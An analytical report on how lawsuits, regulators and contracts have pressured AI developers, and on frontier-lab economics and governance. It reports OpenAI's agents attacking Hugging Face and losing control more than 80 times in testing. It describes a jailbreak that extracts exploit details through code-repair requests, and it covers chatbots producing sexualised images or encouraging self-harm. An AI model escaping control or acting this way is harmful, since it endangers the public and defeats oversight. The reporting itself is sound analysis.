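The most important term in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets a safety committee of the non-profit's board halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. OpenAI must also give Bonta 21 days' notice before any change of control and pay for the experts he hires to review it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee's chair must sit on the non-profit's board but not the company's, so that at least one person overseeing safety has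 no duty to shareholders.

OpenAI gave up some freedom but got what it had wanted most, ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The non-profit's larger stake also cost other shareholders money. Earlier reports had put that stake at 9% to 19%, which would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion at OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion. If those reports were right, raising it to 26% added between $35 billion and $85 billion. Fair financial treatment was one of Jennings's aims, but nobody outside the talks knows how much of the increase she caused.

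In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), OpenAI's chairman, Taylor, wrote that the company was better for the changes it had made. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the deal had many gaps. Not For Private Gain called it a substantial improvement on the first plan but pointed to several weaknesses. The non-profit and the company have almost the same board members. Two-thirds of the other shareholders can vote to remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year. And the non-profit receives its extra shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year, which gives the people responsible for safety a financial reason to favour speed.

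### Have the terms held?

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported this in September, but found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had any staff of its own.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a much harder test for the committee. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation that later produced the attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about this or about earlier warning signs. If nobody did, the committee's power to halt a release was of little use, because OpenAI was still testing the model that caused the damage.

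OpenAI has met at least one deadline. The agreement required OpenAI to appoint, by late October 2026, a second director who would serve only on the non-profit's board. In September the OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked for the US government, and put him on the safety committee. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not their intent. It also criticises OpenAI for removing the word "safety" from its mission statement and dissolving its Preparedness team shortly before the attack.

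The written terms have lasted for a year, partly because OpenAI cannot cancel its agreement with California without the state's written consent. It is less certain that the terms have made OpenAI's decisions much safer. No rival had to accept similar terms. Anthropic and xAI had never been charities, so charity law gave the attorneys general no comparable power over them.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the non-profit that is supposed to oversee it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment because its culture put growth and rapid development ahead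 of safety. He also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it gave his office little of the information he demanded.

No court has yet tested these allegations, and the suit's effect is unknown. OpenAI announced new safeguards in August, three months before Bonta sued, so the suit did not cause them. An injunction could change how OpenAI tests its next models. A penalty at the end of a long case would have less effect unless it were very large, and either would apply only to OpenAI.

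### Chatbots and minors

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters and imitations of real people. The family of Sewell Setzer III sued the company in October 2024. Setzer, who was 14, had died by suicide after forming a sexual relationship with its chatbots. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company introduced changes on the day of the lawsuit to stop minors from having sexual conversations with the characters.

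Two families in Texas brought another suit, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged a child to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be reasonable. Several states opened investigations, and the Federal Trade Commission questioned seven companies about how their chatbots affect children. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Character.AI announced it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters from 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day, and it would also introduce age checks.

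SiliconANGLE (2025) put the loss from the ban at about 10% of the company's 20 million users. The company gave up much more with the ban than with the filter it had introduced on the day of the first lawsuit, and it took another year of pressure before it did so. The company said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators. Two senators had also announced a proposal on the subject the day before, which may have made a voluntary ban look better than waiting for a law.

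Other companies faced some of the same pressure. The federal inquiry also covered OpenAI, which was being sued over another teenager's suicide. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Meta promised new parental controls after Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples in the guidelines were inaccurate and that it had removed them.

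These responses were weaker than a ban, so a teenager who loses access to one chatbot can switch to another. If half of Character.AI's two million young users moved to equally risky chatbots, its ban would protect only the other half. A law can cover every company. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. It is less strict than Character.AI's ban, but no company can win young users by ignoring it.

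The ban also depends on a company that may not survive. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing high costs and possible litigation (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They also had reason to worry about the data. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reported that 2.1 million American accounts belonged to people who had said they were under 18, a figure that leaves out any children who lied about their age.

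In November, Nguyen (2026) announced in *Keeping Kids Safe* that Oregon's attorney general had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of users' chats and personal information. That protects the data, but a buyer could still let children use the service again.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is weak evidence of selection against careful companies, because the ban drove away only a tenth of its users and many of its legal troubles came from its earlier conduct. The case is better evidence about what firms pass on, since a buyer would get an exact copy of Character.AI's software but would not have to adopt its caution.

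### Grok's images

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Some of the pictures showed children. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

Governments responded quickly. India gave X 72 hours to act. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. California and the European Commission opened their own investigations later that month.

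X first limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Critics said this merely turned the abuse into a paid service. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for anyone on X. Malaysia restored access to Grok later in January and Indonesia at the start of February, after the company gave assurances.

The change was incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in early February found that it still produced sexualised images of people, even when the reporters said the subjects had not agreed. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta all refused similar requests from the reporters.

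The governments were asking xAI to do what its main competitors already did, so it could comply without falling behind them in anything most customers wanted. It did lose a way of standing out, since Musk had promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots. Although xAI had strong reasons to comply and little to lose commercially, the change it made was easy to get round.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

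Under its 2025 contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, Anthropic did not allow the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. These limits led to a dispute, and early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

The Pentagon argued that elected governments and the law should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February to agree. Amodei refused the day before the deadline.

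The penalty went beyond losing the contract. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. He also said military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic. The company's executives later told a court that the designation could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

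Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under a different law while it considered the case. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies.

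OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It said the contract respected similar limits, but it accepted the "lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused. After an outcry, Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance.

Some consumers switched from ChatGPT to Claude. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before, while downloads of Claude rose 51%. Claude also reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. The deletions may still have involved a small share of ChatGPT users. If one in a thousand normally deletes the app each day, a 295% rise means that about four in a thousand did so that Saturday. The figures also don't measure how many people later came back. But they show that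 customers can notice a company's position on safety and act on it within a day, which many boycotts don't achieve.

Anthropic kept both limits, but the Pentagon hardly needed the company to drop them, because a competitor was willing to supply what it wanted. Competition made the government's threat far more credible than it would have been if every frontier developer had refused. Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier, and that pledge would have put it on Anthropic's side of this dispute.

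### The withdrawal of two models

Less than four months after that deadline, the same government penalised Anthropic for safeguards that were too weak. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

The administration said the reason was a "jailbreak" (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that it had learned about from Amazon. Officials had phoned Amodei and complained that he did not take the problem seriously enough. Fable refused direct requests to hack into a computer, but would look for weaknesses in a program when asked to repair the code. An attacker could study the repairs to work out how to exploit the original program.

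Anthropic's staff flew to Washington for talks the following Monday. The administration wanted the company to fix the jailbreak before Fable returned, but it is hard to define what Fable should refuse to do. Programmers have to find a security flaw before they can repair it, so a model that could not find flaws would be much less useful for repairing them. Older models still on sale, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find the weaknesses in the government's example. Withdrawing Fable therefore removed little of the danger officials had described, though a more capable model might have found other flaws that the older ones would miss.

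The two models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The interruption was costly because the company's best products had just gone on sale, and some customers will have turned to OpenAI or Google in the meantime. OpenAI faced some pressure too, and limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice. An executive order from the same month had asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Once officials have shown that they can remove a model from the market overnight, a developer may find it hard to treat a request for early access as voluntary, possibly long after the withdrawal has ended.

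### Speed, cost and rivals

| Case | Main lever | How soon the company changed | Cost to the company | Did rivals face the same demand? | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring | Charity law | Seven months to the reversal, a year to the final terms | Less control over safety decisions and a larger stake for the non-profit | No | The terms were in force a year later, with doubts about oversight |
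| Character.AI and minors | Lawsuits and official inquiries | The same day for a filter, a year for the ban | About 2 million users | Partly | At risk since the bankruptcy |
| Grok's images | National blocks and possible fines | Four days after the first block | One feature | They already refused such requests | Only in part |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Loss of government business | It did not change | A contract and possibly billions in revenue | Yes, and OpenAI accepted | Anthropic kept its limits |
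| Withdrawal of two models | Export controls | The same day | 19 days without its best models | In a milder form | Until 1 July |

Orders that stopped a product from operating worked fastest, but it takes longer to work out how a company should behave once it starts again. The Commerce Department's order worked within hours and the governments' blocks on Grok within days, while the attorneys general took a year to settle OpenAI's structure. That year of negotiation produced detailed terms that a court can enforce, whereas X's quick fix left gaps that reporters found within weeks.

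Companies also responded faster when they had less to give up. Character.AI could add a filter in a day, but it took a year to adopt a ban that turned away a tenth of its users. This fits the sceptics' view that companies make the easiest concessions first. It doesn't support their stronger claim that companies make no others, because both the ban and OpenAI's agreement required the companies to give up a lot.

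Rivals had already set the standard that governments wanted Grok to meet, which made it easier for xAI to comply. In the Pentagon dispute, rivals weakened the position of the company that refused by offering the Pentagon a replacement. A government that buys AI can use competition in this way to weaken safety limits, but it could also use competition to strengthen them by buying only well-tested models.

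Five prominent disputes cannot show how often outside pressure works, since complaints that companies ignored rarely become famous. They also provide little evidence about whether pressure can get companies to make the largest sacrifices. The attorneys general, the families suing Character.AI and the governments that blocked Grok all won changes, but the companies remained free to build more capable models as fast as before. Only the June order cut customers off from a frontier developer's best models, and it did not require the developer, Anthropic, to stop training the next ones.

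## Who builds advanced AI, and for what purposes

The most capable AI models cost so much to develop that very few organisations can build them. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the costs and progress of AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* identifies the five laboratories with the most computing power in late 2025 as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have had a narrow lead over Google DeepMind, with Anthropic well behind. All five are companies or parts of companies, and only OpenAI began as a charity.

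### What it costs to compete

In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg puts the cost of the most expensive training run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023. The cost has therefore doubled about once a year, which is at the slow end of the range that Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024) for the previous eight years.

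A rich foundation could pay for one such training run, but it would struggle to fund the earlier experiments, the failed attempts and the chips that run the finished model for customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A typical data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and equip. That is two-thirds of the 2025 endowment of Harvard, the richest university (about $57 billion). Developers can rent computing power instead, but universities can't do so on this scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A university with 1,000 H100s would need more than four and a half years to do the calculations OpenAI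 could do in a day. Academics can still study and modify models that companies publish, which costs far less, but they have little influence over what the next frontier model will be.

Smaller companies have a similar problem. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Smaller companies can partly catch up by hiring experienced staff or by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. In theory, a company that copies the leaders needs fewer experiments and can put more of its research computing into the final training run. Epoch AI found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. Distillation copies a model's abilities more easily than its developer's safety practices.

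Much of the money comes from cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The largest of them spent $156.1 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in the first three months of 2026, and Epoch AI expects them to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn money from demand for computing power whichever developer's model wins.

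In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a catastrophe is less likely when fewer firms share the same resources, so high costs may make the race safer by keeping companies out. But the companies that remain face large bills. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the leases alone equal about six years of revenue. Anthropic can afford the leases only if it grows a great deal, so a long slowdown would be much harder for it to bear than a short one.

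The company could afford a short pause. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand in October, enough to cover more than three years of computing at the third-quarter rate. A shortage of chips also makes brief pauses cheaper, because a developer that stops a training run can earn money by using the same chips to serve waiting customers. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated, in an analysis summarised in *The Epoch Brief*, that demand for AI models' output was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply it only three- to fourfold.

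### Companies that joined and left the race

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a personal assistant. In March 2024 its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff moved to Microsoft. Adept, which was developing AI agents for office work, lost its chief executive and part of its team to Amazon that June. In August the founders of Character.AI returned to Google. In each case the larger company also paid to license the smaller one's technology.

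All three companies stopped competing to build the most capable models, but none closed at the time, so a list of company closures would have missed their exits. They apparently left because they could not keep up with the cost. There is no sign that they were more careful than the companies that stayed.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. It joined SpaceX in February 2026, which gave it the backing of a large rocket and satellite company. SpaceX sold shares to the public that June (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO, $1.4 Trillion*).

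Some newer laboratories have raised large sums without a product. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025. That year Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab before it had released anything.

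A frontier developer can go for years without profit as long as investors expect profits later, although Alchian wrote that a firm needs some profit to survive. Epoch AI cites an optimistic internal projection that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion. Investors kept funding the company, and according to Mowshowitz, it brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

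Investors can also become less willing to fund AI developers. OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

This group is poorly suited to the kind of selection that Hendrycks describes. If the five leading laboratories disappeared as often as listed companies do, there would still be an even chance that all five would last another two years. They are also too young for many companies to have descended from them, and Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, deliberately made their company different. Staff also carry methods between rivals, which makes the companies' engineering more alike and leaves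 less variation for selection to act on.

The limited evidence does not fit the claim that careful developers lose ground. Anthropic had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and its spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Investors also backed Safe Superintelligence even though it had promised not to rush a product to market. But Anthropic may have grown because programmers liked its models, and as it grew, it weakened its promise to pause training. A successful company could therefore adapt by becoming less careful, even if no careful company fails.

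### Who can refuse

Directors of an ordinary company can turn down profitable work if they have a plausible business reason, because American courts rarely second-guess such decisions. The people who can replace the directors usually constrain them more than the courts do.

| Developer | Form | Who chooses the directors | What the directors can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation | A trust chooses most of them, and the founders normally decide the rest | Profitable products or customers, for the sake of the public benefit |
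| OpenAI | Unlisted public benefit corporation | Its non-profit | Any release, and on safety they may not consider profit |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders, with about half the votes held by its two founders | Alphabet's board can refuse anything, but the laboratory cannot overrule it |
| Meta and SpaceXAI | Parts of larger companies | In practice Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk | Whatever Zuckerberg or Musk is willing to refuse |
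| Chinese developers | Private firms, listed firms and divisions | Founders, parent companies and investors, some of them state funds | Little that officials insist on, and no use of a model once anyone can download it |

Public benefit corporation status protects directors who choose caution, but it does little to make them cautious. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit, and courts give directors wide discretion. In an unlisted company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic would cost about $30 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, an amount that groups seeking either more safety or higher profits could afford.

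Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed to add a stronger check. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who advised on the Trust, explains that it gives people with no financial stake the power to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the Trust could, for example, ensure that managers have reason to test models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details.

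Anthropic published many of those details in its October 2026 prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement*. One special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors can't outvote them. Mowshowitz reads the document as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. On that reading, the arrangement answers only half of the objection, because the Trust is well protected from investors who want more speed but much less protected from the people who run the company.

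The Trust's powers are also slow to use. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that it has no authority over strategy or daily management. If managers planned to release a dangerous model next week, the trustees could advise against it or replace directors, who would then have to stop the managers in time. Four of the five seats are filled. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as the head of a global health organisation, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a board for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

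A laboratory inside a large company has even less formal power. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021. But Google's advertising income can support the laboratory through a delay that might frighten a smaller company's investors. Because their founders control Meta and SpaceX, Zuckerberg or Musk could order a long pause against the wishes of every other shareholder, or refuse one that everybody else wanted.

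Chinese developers vary in ownership and funding. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is a listed company, and several city governments have invested in Z.ai through state funds. Some developers are reconsidering whether it pays to publish their models' weights. AI Proem reports in *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* that Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, left after disagreeing with the chief executive, who wanted to make more money from AI while Lin favoured open models. The account relies on industry insiders, so Lin may have had other reasons.

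Ownership and supply contracts also connect the rivals. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, though Google competes with it directly. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) describes another contract under which Anthropic buys computing power from SpaceX's xAI division. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, such ties should make a race safer, because a company loses less when the winner is a rival it partly owns or supplies. The ties may also worry competition authorities, because a company with less to lose has less incentive to compete.

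### Selling shares to the public

On 18 November, Anthropic priced its initial public offering, the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange, at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). It was selling about 956 million new shares, which would raise $79 billion before fees. *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The final price was above the range of $70 to $78 that Anthropic had announced a week earlier. The duty to consider the public did not keep investors away, though an ordinary company might have fetched an even higher price.

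Those investors can't vote the founders out. Their shares together carry at most 49.9% of the general vote, and according to the prospectus they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". There are two exceptions. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their special share is voted the way the public votes. The share also disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust would then still choose most of the board, but the public would decide everything else that shareholders vote on.

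Until then, shareholders will have more influence through the share price than through their votes, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and may need to sell more shares to cover its computing bills. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that companies with such high valuations face pressure to justify them by continuing to release better models. Parekh reports that chip companies and their suppliers planned to buy $26 billion of the shares. These investors have a further reason to want growth, since it would increase demand for chips.

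Activists also gain leverage, since Anthropic now has a daily share price that a protest can lower. A fall of 0.4%, the average in Soule and Brayden King's study, would cost its shareholders $6 billion. Founders who control the votes could ignore such a fall more safely than most managers could, but they would lose money too, since each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price.

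Companies are cautious about what they promise in a prospectus because investors can sue over misleading statements. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would let in outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced the delay to its next model without an industry-wide agreement. A company that made modest promises when it sold its shares can do more than it promised, but a shareholder who wanted speed could cite the same prospectus against a delay.

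OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It now expects to sell shares in the first half of 2027. Its agreement with California would still bind it after a listing, but new investors would be paying a price that assumes rapid growth.

### What each source of income rewards

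OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that most of the company's revenue now comes from businesses (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). It previously depended mainly on ChatGPT subscriptions. Anthropic has long sold mostly to businesses, and writing software is one of the main uses of its models. OpenAI has also begun selling advertising.

How customers pay affects what a developer wants from its models. Suppose each question costs Larch, the fictional AI company, two cents to answer. A typical user has to ask its current model 300 questions a month to get what they need, but would have to ask a clearer model only 200. The table shows Larch's monthly profit from that user.

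| How Larch is paid | 300 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription of $20 a month | $14 | $16 |
| Advertising worth 3 cents a question | $3 | $2 |
| Usage fee of 5 cents a question | $9 | $6 |

Subscriptions give a developer reason to offer the clearer model, whereas advertising favors the one that keeps people asking. Under usage fees, the customer pays for every question, so the worse model brings in more money per customer but is also more expensive to use. The clearer model would cut the customer's bill from $15 to $10, and Larch would earn more overall if this increased its number of customers by more than half. A business that compares suppliers will notice such a difference. Subscriptions also give the developer some reason to make its model flattering and hard to leave, since people cancel services they seldom open.

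MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) predicts that a listing will pressure OpenAI to earn more from advertising. Google and Meta already make most of their money that way. The AI Now Institute describes how Meta can use AI to produce and test huge numbers of advertisements, and to link products that appear in users' photographs and videos. For that work, a model's cost and its ability to predict what people will click on matter much more to Meta than whether it can work alone for a day.

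Government contracts bring in little money directly. Each of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements was worth at most about 1% of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter. Government contracts reward reliability and secure systems, but also a willingness to permit uses a developer might prefer to forbid. Governments have more leverage than their spending suggests, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

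China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to *The finances of AI*. LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China's AI models really make money* says they rely on income from cloud platforms, custom projects and charges for computing, and often give models away or sell them cheaply to attract customers. A company that earns its money from the cloud wants a model cheap to run and easy to adapt. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that free models also help China's manufacturers, who can use them cheaply in factories and robots and collect data to improve later systems.

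### Replacing workers or helping them

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019) that companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into giving them new things to do. One reason they give is that taxes on labor encourage employers to automate. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 and the employer pays another $10,000 in payroll tax. An AI system that does the same work for $55,000 saves the employer $5,000, but society spends at least $5,000 more than it needs to, because the clerk was willing to do the job for $50,000. If the system cost $30,000, replacing the clerk would save resources as well as money, though the clerk would still need another job.

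Those who trust the market more can reply that businesses pay for AI because it is useful to them. Anthropic earned more than three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as it had projected for all of 2025, and businesses don't usually increase their spending that fast on something that doesn't work. This growth has made it much harder to believe the AI Now Institute's 2025 view that there was little demand behind the spending and that many firms were buying AI because they feared being left behind.

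AI can be useful to the employer who buys it and still harm the workers it replaces. In the worst case for a clerk, the AI takes over the job and the employer is completely satisfied. Products designed to hold attention raise a different concern, because the users themselves may regret the time they spend. This concern applies more to Meta, Google and the free version of ChatGPT than to models that businesses pay to use. As OpenAI and Anthropic come to depend on business customers, they have less reason to hold people's attention and more reason to sell systems that can do a whole job.

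Developers also build AI for their own use. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Customers don't pay for this work directly and can't refuse to buy it. A business that wants a more careful coding assistant can change suppliers, but it has no similar way to influence an internal model used to design the next one.
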